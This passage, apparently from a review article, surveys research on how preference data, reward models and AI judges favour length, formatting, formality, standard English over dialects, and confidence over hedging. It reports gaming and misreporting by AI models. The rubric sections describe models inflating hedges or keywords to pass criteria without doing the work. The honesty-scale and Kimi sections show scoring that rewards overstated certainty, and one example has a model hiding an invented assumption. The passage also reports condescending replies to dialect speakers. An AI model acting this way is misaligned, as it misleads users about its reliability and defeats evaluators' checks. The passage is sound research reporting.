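Papers vary in how often they use the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51 per cent of papers contain a use that annoys the first reader, and 42 per cent contain one that annoys the second. The researchers conjecture that a rater who compares two answers may see a disavowal once and take it for care. They suggest that preference data can't record how tiresome the phrase becomes, because the rater never sees the same model's next hundred answers. The same explanation would apply to any other habit that is pleasant once and irritating when repeated.

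### Length and layout

A preference for length is much better documented than a preference for any phrase. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that choosing the longer answer matches 57.1 per cent of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, and 57.7 per cent in PRISM. Length therefore helps predict which answer wins, but it leaves more than two in five choices unexplained.

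Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured 40 traits in the same way across three datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read each pair and picked the answer that had more of a trait, or marked the trait as irrelevant. The researchers then calculated:

strength = (2 × share of relevant pairs in which raters chose that answer − 1) × share of pairs in which the trait was relevant

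Strength runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. For example, if Gemini found a difference in formality in every pair, a strength of 0.17 would mean that raters chose the more formal answer 58.5 per cent of the time.

| The answer … | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| has a numbered list | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
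| uses more bold and italics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| uses more emojis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| uses more formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| uses more casual language | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Strength is close to zero for any trait that few answers have, however much raters like or dislike it, so the zeros for emojis don't show that raters are indifferent to them. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters and reward models favoured emojis.

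AI judges can differ from people, and from each other, in how strongly they favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini favoured them 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 mini, favoured them about 2 points less than people did. A developer who replaces raters with an AI judge could therefore make a chatbot wordier or slightly terser, depending on the judge.

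A reward model can learn to favour a layout from very little data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers added biased pairs to clean preference data. In 0.7 per cent of the training pairs, a bold answer beat the same answer in plain type, and in another 1.4 per cent, a list beat the same answer without one. The reward model trained on this data preferred bold answers 89.0 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent of the time.

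That result is relevant to the two answers about stale bread, which differed only in grammar. Such pairs may affect a reward model even if they are rare in real data. Real raters would be less consistent than the artificial labels in this experiment, so the effect of grammar would probably be weaker.

Developers know about these preferences and try to correct them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers to maths questions, which can be correct whether long or short. An older model scored wordy answers higher, while some leading newer ones overcorrected and scored them lower. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and with at least as much formatting. People sometimes want the short, plain answer, and a reward model that relies on length will get those cases wrong.

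### Formality and correct English

Preferences about formality depend much more on the audience. In the table above, PRISM's participants favoured formal language and slightly disfavoured casual language, while visitors to Chatbot Arena had almost no preference. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast between Reddit users, who preferred informality and jokes, and raters in PRISM and HH-RLHF (an early Anthropic dataset), who disliked them. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation of a text into features that people can often interpret, so the researchers did not have to choose the features in advance.

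The setting may matter as much as the people. A joke that suits a Reddit thread could seem flippant in PRISM, where many conversations were about controversial subjects. *HumT DumT* offers some evidence of a wider pattern. Across several datasets, chosen answers were about 4 per cent less human-like in tone than rejected ones, and they were also less human-like within every topic. But a human-like tone is different from a casual one, and the measure also responds to other features, such as warmth.

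AI judges may favour formality more than people do. When Findeis and colleagues analysed MultiPref by type of judge, formal language had a strength of 0.10 or 0.11 for experts, 0.12 or 0.13 for non-experts and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. These figures are slightly higher than the combined figure in the table. Experts also favoured length and formatting less than non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

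All these figures depend on how Gemini rates formality, and other models rate it differently. In a separate comparison of chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as more formal than GPT-4o's, with a strength of 0.17, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same answers as less formal, at −0.26. Findeis and colleagues checked their AI annotations against human ones for ten traits, but not for formality. The preference for formal English in PRISM is therefore less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

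Developers may also adapt a model's register to the people who will judge it. In 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena was wordier than the publicly released version in nearly every pair, used far more bold and italics, and was less formal, with a strength of −0.37. Meta may have tuned the Arena version to win votes, but the comparison shows only how the two versions differed.

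There is less evidence about correctness. None of the 40 traits in *Feedback Forensics* concerns grammar or spelling, and tuned models make so few errors that ordinary preference data may contain few useful pairs. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to film reviews. In one example, a reward model gave −7.6 to a review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite" and −5.6 to a corrected version. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, that two-point lead would give the corrected version an 88 per cent chance of winning. But typing errors slow a reader down, so a low score for "wsa" does not imply a low score for "ain't". That would need to be tested with dialect.

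### What a correlation leaves open

Reber and colleagues used those errors to test a way of separating causes. The simplest way to measure whether a reward model favours long answers is to compare the average scores of long and short ones. But long answers may also be more accurate or better organised, and the averages mix these effects with that of length. Findeis and colleagues found these traits linked in their data, where Gemini tended to pick the same answer as more factually correct, longer and better structured.

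A better way is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only one feature changes. But the model changes other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typing errors without being asked. Reber and colleagues therefore had it rewrite each answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. GPT-4o corrects typing errors in both, so the corrections should cancel out.

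Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite on a feature that should make no difference, whether a review begins with a vowel. When they added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, the simple average and the single rewrite both suggested that an initial vowel lowered the reward model's score. The double rewrite correctly found almost no effect. It also found much smaller effects of length than the simple average did when they applied it to several leading reward models. They concluded that the well-known preference for length may be mainly an artefact of how people had measured it.

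The control clauses in the "rather than" study suggest that extra text can still raise a score, at least in a single sentence and with newer reward models. This is compatible with the result from Reber and colleagues, who tried to change only length, because an added clause also adds information.

Researchers can apply such methods to a reward model because it can score as many rewritten answers as they like. They can't ask the raters behind an old dataset how they would have judged a different wording. HelpSteer2's odds ratio of 1.37 for "rather than" could mean that its raters liked the phrase, that they liked careful distinctions, or that the better models in the dataset used the phrase more. Zamaraeva and colleagues controlled only for length, so their analysis doesn't rule out the last two explanations.

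Even proof that the phrase is preferred would not show why. HelpSteer3's guidelines call for clarity, and a rater might choose a contrast because it makes a point clearer or because it sounds like good writing. Distinguishing between these reasons would take an experiment that randomly assigns guidelines to raters.

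## Tests with dialect and nonstandard English

Researchers can test for a preference for "correct English" more directly with dialect than with ordinary preference data, because they can put the same content in two varieties and see which one a reward model scores higher. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English (WME), its term for the variety that American schools teach as standard. All 17 reward models in the study scored machine-translated AAL lower than the WME original. When people had written both versions, however, nine of the 17 scored AAL higher.

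### Seventeen reward models and two sets of texts

The translated texts came from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each item has a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. People picked the chosen answer for some items, and for others it came from a stronger model. Mire and colleagues removed items that contained computer code, leaving 1,843, and translated the questions and answers with 20 rules. Ten rules change grammar, for instance by dropping "is" or adding "ain't". The other ten change spelling to suggest pronunciation, such as "otha" for "other".

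The second set contained 2,365 pairs, most of them a tweet in African American Language (AAL) and a human-written version in White Mainstream English (WME). These texts don't answer a question, so the researchers left the question blank when they gave them to the reward models.

A reward model gets a RewardBench item right when it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The 17 models got between 70 and 89 per cent of the White Mainstream English (WME) originals right. All of them did worse on the African American Language (AAL) translations, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

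Mire and colleagues then compared the scores for the two versions of the same text:

| Texts | Models that favoured WME | Models that favoured AAL | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench answers, translated by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Answers to a question in AAL, translated by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers to a question in WME, translated by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |

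Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by how much the scores vary, measures the strength of each preference. On the translated answers, d ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, with an average of 0.68. Under the usual formula for paired scores, and if the differences follow a bell curve, a model with a d of 0.68 scores the AAL version lower about three times in four. On the texts people wrote, d ranged from 0.34 in favour of WME to 0.65 in favour of AAL.

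The last two rows of the table show whether reward models favour a reply in the user's own dialect. The average preference for a WME reply was 0.62 after a question in WME and 0.57 after a question in AAL, so the user's dialect made hardly any difference. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to reply in WME even when the user writes in AAL.

### A refusal and a PIN

One item in Mire and colleagues' paper shows how translation can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The user asks, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The chosen answer politely refuses and mentions privacy, while the rejected answer is "1234".

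In WME, a reward model called Matter compared two answers to a question asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, and correctly scored a refusal higher than "1234". Translation rules then changed the question to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and reworded the refusal, which now says the PIN "should only be known to deh owner of deh device". The rules left "1234" unchanged because it contains no words to translate. After these changes, Matter scored "1234" higher than the refusal.

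Suppose the refusal originally scored a hypothetical 2 and "1234" scored 1. If the altered wording lowers an answer's score by 1.5 points, the refusal falls to 0.5, below "1234", which stays at 1. If both answers had been full paragraphs, the same penalty would have lowered both scores and left their order unchanged. The new wording of the question could also have affected either score.

The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure dislike of AAL, because it also depends on how unevenly the rules alter the two answers and whether they obscure the content. In another item, the rules turned the correct answer to 45 divided by 9 into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which might make a human reader hesitate. A reward model preferred the wrong answer, "22.5".

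### Whether the translations are AAL

Some of the translations contain plain mistakes. The rules turned "each other" into "eat otha" and "manage" into "manned", which are different words and not features of a dialect. AAL speakers had checked the rules in earlier research. Three of them found each grammar rule acceptable at least 91.4 per cent of the time, but a long answer can need many changes. If an answer has ten, each with that minimum chance of being acceptable, the chance that all ten are acceptable is:

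0.914^10 ≈ 41%

Linguistics students who speak African American Language (AAL) rated text with the spelling rules applied at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping its meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A program that estimates dialect gave the translated answers a 10 per cent probability of being AAL, compared with 6 per cent before translation and 39 per cent for AAL written by people.

Most of the pairs written by people began as AAL tweets that crowd workers rewrote in WME, so the WME version is the translation rather than the AAL one. If reward models tend to prefer originals to rewrites, they would favour WME in the first set and AAL in this one. Reward models also don't normally score anything like these tweets, which are presented without a question.

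Mire and colleagues also found that the most AAL-like of these texts scored lowest with nine of the 17 models. That comparison is between different tweets, so differences in topic could explain the pattern.

The experiment clearly shows that reward models give lower scores to chatbot answers that these rules have altered, but not how they would score answers that AAL speakers wrote for a chatbot. Mire and colleagues call for a dataset of such answers, which would answer that question better than either of their own datasets.

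### Unfamiliar text

Even natural AAL might score low because the models were trained on so little of it. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compares AAL with standard American English at each stage of a model's processing, from splitting text into tokens to giving an answer.

Tokenizers split AAL into slightly more tokens than standard English, about 0.07 more per word. To test whether this caused the models' lower accuracy on questions in AAL, Yang made nine models read letter by letter. The accuracy gap grew for five models and shrank for four, so tokenization was not the main cause.

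The next test concerned what a base model would learn from a text. Yang calculated the adjustment that each text would make to the model during training, and measured how similar two adjustments were. Two versions of one problem ought to teach a model nearly the same thing, but they did not:

| Texts compared | Similarity of the adjustments |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated problems in standard English | 0.57 |
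| A problem in standard English and the same problem with 5 per cent of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| A problem in standard English and the same problem with 15 per cent of characters missing | 0.36 |
| A problem in standard English and the same problem in AAL | 0.35 |

By this measure, rewriting a problem in AAL disrupts a base model about as much as deleting every seventh letter. The models also predicted AAL less well, giving each token a probability about 1.75 times lower on average. Reward models start out as language models, so they are probably less familiar with AAL too.

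Five of the 17 reward models in the Mire and colleagues study are chatbots trained directly on preference data. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the tuned chatbot is to write it than the model it started from, so text that both are unlikely to write doesn't automatically score low. Comparing these five with the other 12 gives a rough check on whether unfamiliarity explains the preference for WME. On the translated answers, the five preferred WME less strongly, with an average d of 0.52 compared with 0.75. On the texts people wrote, four of the five favoured AAL, including the three that favoured it most among all 17. This suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the preference for WME, although the five models also differ from the rest in other ways.

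A better check would add a third version of each answer, in WME with typing errors that make it as hard to predict as the AAL version. If a reward model scored the AAL version lower than the one with errors, unfamiliarity alone could not be the reason. Yang ran comparisons of this kind on language models but not on reward models. The language models lost more accuracy on AAL than on damaged text.

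A model's bias against African American Language (AAL) may come from raters' disapproval or from too little AAL in its training data. The cause may not matter to a user, because the chatbot answers in White Mainstream English either way. But better guidelines could correct raters' disapproval, while a lack of data would call for more text in AAL.

### Unstable rewards and stubborn associations

Yang also tested ten reward models but, unlike Mire and colleagues, changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. A model that judged content alone would have given the answer the same score both times. Five models scored it higher after the standard English question, three scored it higher after the AAL question, and two showed no clear difference.

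The preference also depended on the task. Averaged over the ten models, scores for programming problems were 0.43 points higher with the standard question, while scores for planning problems were 0.14 points lower. All these effects were small. Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 also had opposite preferences. The one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured standard questions by 0.41 points, and the one built on the tuned version favoured AAL questions by 0.19. A reward model's scores can evidently depend on the model it was built from as well as on the preferences it learns.

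The result was different again when Yang had reward models score single words as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than words found only in the standard ones, such as "calculate" and "regardless". The words don't match in meaning, and none is a sensible reply, so the test is little evidence about grammar. But it makes it unlikely that reward models simply penalize a list of dialect words.

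These results concern scores for answers. Other researchers have tested what models associate with the people who speak a dialect, using a method from the 1960s called the matched-guise test. Listeners hear the same message in two accents and describe the speaker, so any difference in their descriptions must come from the accent. In the version for language models, which Valentin Hofmann and others introduced in 2024, a model completes a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] is …", once with a tweet in AAL and once with the same tweet in standard English. The association score for a trait such as "brilliant" is:

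average of ln(probability of the trait after AAL / probability of the trait after standard English)

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAL. Researchers call bias found this way covert because nobody mentions race.

Hofmann's group found the strongest covert bias in models trained on human feedback, but they tested finished models, so they could not tell what that training had changed. In *Aligning to What*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

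Before and after training, Llama 3 associated very flattering and very unflattering traits with AAL and neutral ones with standard English. With the most common training method, the average association score rose by 0.175, which makes a trait about 19 per cent more likely after AAL relative to standard English. The rise was nearly the same for every trait, so flattering and unflattering traits both became more likely. Mistral started with a different pattern, which training also barely changed.

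Barnhart and colleagues got similar results with two other training methods, longer training, and two other preference datasets. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 items of the preference data into AAL, in case the models needed more exposure to it, but the old pattern remained. It may not persist under much heavier training. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3 had a flatter pattern, but it associated most traits, good and bad, with standard English.

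Their training was light by commercial standards and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Still, the associations were already in the base models before any rater compared answers. Raters who follow guidelines about harmlessness might do little to remove them, especially if the answers they compare rarely involve dialect.

### Nigerian, Indian and Singaporean English

Most of this research concerns one American dialect. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, covered ten varieties of English. They sent about 50 informal messages in each variety to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old, and counted how many of ten distinctive features appeared in the messages and in the replies. This is the number in the replies as a percentage of the number in the messages:

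| Variety | Features kept |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| African American | 3% |
| Singaporean | 3% |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the features counted for American English, such as the "-s" in "that helps", are hard to avoid in any standard reply. The replies sometimes kept a user's vocabulary. GPT-3.5's reply to a Kenyan letter that mentioned nyama choma (grilled meat) repeated the term but did not copy the letter's grammar. Even replies to British users shifted towards American spelling, using British spelling about 40 percentage points less often than the users' messages did.

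Varieties with more potential speakers kept more of their features, which suggests that the amount of training text in each variety matters. Fleisig and colleagues did not test a base model, so they can't show whether raters' preferences contributed.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, separated dialect from prestige by testing two kinds of Nigerian English. Nigerian Standard English is the formal variety taught in schools, and Nigerian Pidgin is a widely spoken vernacular that many people dismiss as broken English. They gave ten models 260 statements in both varieties, in AAL and in standard American English, and prompted them to judge each speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Unflattering adjectives were about 17 per cent more likely after AAL than after standard American English, 13 per cent more likely after Pidgin, and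 15 per cent less likely after Nigerian Standard English.

The two Nigerian varieties fared differently, which suggests that the models were not reacting only to Nigerian identity. Abdullah and Orji conclude that prestige has its own effect. Formality is a simpler explanation, since the American sentences were rewritten tweets, while a language model wrote the Nigerian ones. The ten models predicted Nigerian Standard English more easily than the other three varieties, including standard American English.

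The claim that models penalize neighbours and roommates who use Nigerian Standard English is also doubtful. It rests on a drop in the average for good and bad adjectives combined, which fell mainly because the bad adjectives became less likely.

For Pidgin, "foreign" rose most, becoming 135 per cent more likely for a neighbour. But many good adjectives also became more likely, and "loud" and "quiet" rose almost equally for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a consistent stereotype. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how unpredictable a variety is and how many unflattering adjectives are associated with it. The correlation is based on only four data points, one for each variety, so it is weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes bias.

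There is less evidence on Indian and Singaporean English in reward models. Yang found that language models had even more trouble predicting these varieties than AAL, but the texts came from translation rules and may share the faults of the translated AAL. The best evidence on second-language English is Wu and Aji's experiment, in which GPT-4 rated correct answers with a learner's grammar lower than fluent answers with major factual errors. That result doesn't carry over to Indian English, which is a variety with its own rules rather than a set of learner's mistakes.

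### What dialect speakers want from a chatbot

A reward model that favours replies in standard English may match what dialect speakers want. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) expected AAL speakers to prefer replies in AAL. In their study, 498 AAL speakers watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A chatbot suggested answers in AAL for one video and in standard English for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion or work out the answer themselves, which let the researchers measure how much they relied on the chatbot as well as what they thought of it.

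The first group accepted more suggestions from the chatbot that used standard English, trusted it more, found it less frustrating and preferred it overall. A second group of 487 people who use queer slang also relied more on the standard English chatbot, but they had no clear preference between the two and felt a stronger social presence with the one that used their slang.

*Finding A Voice* (2025) reports a similar result for written chatbots. Chatbots that used AAL did no better than standard ones, even among AAL speakers, who judged other people's conversations instead of having their own. In spoken conversations, however, users preferred a chatbot with an African American voice. People may object less to a chatbot using their community's speech when they hear it than when they read it.

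When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of a message, native speakers found that its replies showed less understanding and more stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed more understanding than GPT-3.5's, but they were also 18 per cent more stereotyped.

These studies give developers good reason not to make a chatbot reply in AAL by default. They tested dialect, so they don't show whether the same people would like a more casual standard English. The participants were also answering factual questions or judging short conversations, and someone who wants help with song lyrics may feel differently.

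People who prefer replies in standard English may still want to write in dialect, and their preference doesn't excuse treating them worse when they do. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told to imitate the writer's variety of English, native speakers found its replies to the less prestigious varieties 15 per cent more condescending and 25 per cent more demeaning than its replies to standard English. Yang found that even GPT-5.5, when it reasoned step by step, solved 88.0 per cent of problems in AAL and 91.1 per cent of the same problems in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAL speakers describe the extra work of switching to mainstream English to get better results from such systems.

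### The missing link to guidelines

None of these studies gave raters different instructions, so none can show that guidelines caused the preference for WME. HelpSteer3's grammar tie-break could contribute, because it allows raters to choose standard grammar when two answers are otherwise equal. But raters can apply it to AAL only if they see answers in AAL, which they rarely do. Mire and colleagues ran their dialect program on the public data behind 13 of the reward models and found an average probability of AAL between 5 and 8 per cent, about the same as for RewardBench's WME answers.

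If the chatbots that raters judged never wrote AAL, the raters can't have rejected it often. The reward models more likely generalized from other choices, such as rejections of answers with typing errors, or got the preference from the language models they were built on. The preference can also appear without human raters. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 picked the winners, had the third-strongest preference for WME on the translated answers (d = 0.93), but no clear preference on the texts people wrote. GPT-4 was also following written instructions, and nobody has tested whether different ones would have changed the result.

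Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, came closest to such a test. They asked three models to rate AAL and standard English versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. The gap between the ratings widened when the models saw both versions together, as raters and AI judges usually see two answers. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect sizes grew by 52 per cent on average. The side-by-side format makes choosing easier, but it may also draw attention to dialect.

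Naming the dialects in the instructions made the gap even wider for two of the three models. Asking for fair and unbiased ratings often narrowed it, but the benefit varied with the wording and between runs, so a developer who adds "be fair to all dialects" to an AI judge's prompt should check that it works. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same rating, but this reduced the gap for only about half the traits.

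Human raters may respond differently. An experiment that randomly assigns guidelines could instruct some raters to treat dialect grammar as correct. Researchers would have to write the African American Language (AAL) answers themselves, ideally with AAL speakers, because ordinary preference data contain almost none.

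## Hedging and confidence

Published instructions barely cover dialect, but many cover hedging, and their advice conflicts. Some developers ask for words such as "perhaps", while others treat them as a fault. The choice affects accuracy as well as style, because "may" and "will" make different claims.

### Instructions for and against doubt

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT include a hedge among their examples of misleading answers. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, replying "It's not totally clear" is misleading because it implies that she did go to jail and only the reason is uncertain. The model should instead correct the user by saying that she never went to jail. OpenAI was objecting to the false implication, but a rater who remembered only the example might also mark down "it's not totally clear" when it is true.

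Other developers ask for hedges. *UltraFeedback* (2023) includes an honesty principle that some of the dataset's models followed. The principle calls for confidence on familiar questions, modesty on unfamiliar ones, and "weakeners such as 'I guess', 'I suppose', 'probably', and 'perhaps'". Zamaraeva and colleagues found that it also made "rather than" more common. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reuses the principle to describe a good answer, and defines "Bad Honesty" partly as failing to express uncertainty. In a pair of answers written to those two descriptions, the hedged answer would be the preferred one by design.

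AI judges also score honesty, on a scale from 1 to 5. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a newer dataset built with UltraFeedback's prompts, sets out the scale in full:

| Score | Heading | Confident answers | Unconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Confidently Incorrect" | Entirely wrong | None |
| 2 | "Confident with Significant Mistakes / Unconfident Incorrect" | Major errors | Entirely wrong |
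| 3 | "Uncertain / 'I Don't Know' / Subtle Mistakes" | Minor errors | Significant mistakes, or no answer |
| 4 | "Correct but Uncertain / Expressed Subtle Mistakes" | None | Correct, or small mistakes with vague doubt |
| 5 | "Correct and Confident / Precisely Express Uncertainty" | Correct | Small mistakes, with doubt about the right part |

An answer without any hedge counts as confident. Doubt therefore adds a point to a wrong answer and takes a point off a right one, which seems a fair way to reward honesty. But a model doesn't know in advance whether it is right. Suppose its answer has a probability p of being correct and is otherwise entirely wrong. On average it can expect these scores:

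- Stating the answer plainly: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p
- Hedging it: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- Replying "I don't know": 3

A plain statement, a hedged answer and "I don't know" all have an expected score of 3 when the model is 50 per cent sure. The plain statement scores best above that level and "I don't know" scores best below it, so the hedged answer never scores higher than both. A model that is 60 per cent sure can expect 3.4 for the plain statement, 3.2 for hedging and 3 for declining, so this scale rewards it for sounding more certain than it is.

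Hedging does raise the honesty score when an answer is mostly right. An answer with a small mistake scores 3 if it sounds sure of everything, 4 if it expresses vague doubt, and 5 if it identifies the doubtful part. Honesty is only one of four scores, alongside truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. "I don't know" would probably score badly on the last two, which further favors guessing.

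*ActiveUltraFeedback* dropped UltraFeedback's instruction to state a confidence level, because it could lead to "artificially lower scores" for answers that expressed doubt. This was a precaution, and the paper reports no measurement of the effect. It kept the instruction to use "I guess" and "perhaps", although its appendix lists that instruction under "truthfulness" instead of "honesty". The judge returns a digit without an explanation, so nobody can check whether a "perhaps" lowered an answer's score.

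Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further and penalized hedging. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) includes the rules for the AI judge that scored answers from the company's model during training. It lists two rules it calls "prescriptive", one against opening with praise for the user and one against explaining why the answer is a good one. A separate passage on limitations mentions a further ban, missing from that list, on "explicit disclaimers, or hedging language", such as "this may not be accurate" and "I might be wrong".

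Moonshot accepts that hedging phrases can show humility, and warns that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty" because of its rules. Another rule adds to this risk by requiring "a single, well-defined answer" when a user expects a choice.

Such rules exist because hedges are easy to add. Many developers now score answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria for a particular task, and a model can learn to satisfy a criterion without doing the work. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists "use of hedging", along with keywords and length, among the surface features that a model can easily inflate. *Rubricon* (2026) gives a prompt for finding weak criteria, including any that reward "I don't know" over "making reasonable assumptions". As an example, it suggests replacing the bad criterion "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" with "States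 the assumed value and applies it consistently throughout the calculation". A model that invents an inflation rate of 5 per cent and uses it throughout would meet the new criterion without telling the user that the figure was a guess.

A model can sound confident as easily as it can hedge. In one prompt, *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs AI judges not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty". It and the other rubric project, published in the same month, therefore push models in opposite directions.

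### One phrase with three uses

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all hedges alike. A hedge can report real uncertainty, soften a remark out of politeness, or act as a disclaimer that protects the company if the answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose a user photographs a restaurant bill and says that the total of £52 looks right. A chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

- Uncertainty: "I might be wrong, because the last price is smudged, but the total should be £42."
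- Politeness: "I might be wrong, but the total should be £42."
- Disclaimer: "I might be wrong, as AI can make mistakes, but the total should be £42."

In the polite version, every price is legible and the chatbot has no real doubt about the sum, so it is hedging only to be tactful about the user's mistake. The disclaimer is true of every answer the chatbot gives, so the user learns nothing about this bill from it. Only the mention of the smudged price gives the user something to check.

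A judge that applies Moonshot's ban to these replies would push all three towards "The total should be £42." The polite reply would lose some tact and the disclaimer almost nothing, but the uncertain reply would lose its warning about the smudged price, which could spare the user a dispute with the waiter. The ban might well allow "If the smudged price is £11, the total should be £42", which expresses the same doubt without commenting on the model's own reliability. But a model would have to learn that distinction from the judge, whose instructions, as Moonshot describes them, don't include it.

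A rule that favours hedging can go wrong in the opposite way. If a judge looks for expressions of uncertainty, the easiest way for a model to satisfy the rule is to add a disclaimer, which can be attached to any answer. The honesty scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback* invites a similar confusion by listing "Refusal to answer" as a sign of uncertainty, since a model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still know how to do it.

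In an example from *UltraFeedback*, a user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D, and GPT-4 scored four answers on how well they followed the instruction. It gave two of them full marks and praised both for advising the user to consult a healthcare professional, which the user hadn't asked about. It gave the other two a 3 and a 4 because they lacked detail. Those answers contained the same advice, so the advice can't explain the difference in score.

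The example also shows that the purposes can be hard to tell apart. Too much vitamin D can be harmful, so a doctor might give the same warning out of concern for the patient. A rater sees only the words and has to guess whether they are meant to protect the user or the company.

### Doubt in preference data

The best-known evidence that raters dislike hedges comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They searched four preference datasets for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain". These are the shares of texts that contained each:

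| Type of phrase | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Weakeners were about 11 per cent rarer in chosen texts than in rejected ones, and strengtheners about 8 per cent rarer. These figures are close, but a direct comparison showed a clearer difference. Weakened texts won 8 per cent less often than strengthened ones and 9 per cent less often than plain ones. Plain texts also beat strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty and have no matching bias towards certainty.

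"Bias" may be too strong a word. In the same paper, when chatbots answered multiple-choice questions, 32 per cent of their hedged answers were correct, compared with 53 per cent of those with a strengthener. If hedged answers in the preference datasets were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected more of them. The counts are not adjusted for accuracy or length. One of the four datasets is described as synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

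Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these datasets, in a way that kept accuracy from affecting the scores. They used 183 questions about capital cities and had the model score 30 common openings, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "maybe" averaged −1.86. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings gives the plain one a 99.7 per cent chance of being preferred. A confident opening would be preferred to a hedged one about 94 per cent of the time.

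That preference is far stronger than the one in the data, where hedged texts lost only slightly more often than they won. Part of the gap may come from the test, because the openings broke off before naming a city and the reward model had probably seen few such fragments in training. Still, the result shows that the model had learned to respond to the wording when there was no fact to judge. The test also covered only one reward model, and an old one.

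### Errors behind a confident tone

Raters may prefer confident answers because they think those answers contain fewer mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human feedback is not gold standard*. They had several models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to make the replies either "cautious, defensive and uncertain" or authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language.

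The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality, a second looked for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Because the tone might have changed the number of real mistakes, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. They admit they were not strictly unbiased judges.

Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, but their tone seems to have made crowd workers suspect mistakes.

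In this experiment, a confident tone affected crowd workers' judgement of the facts, but complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors they reported.

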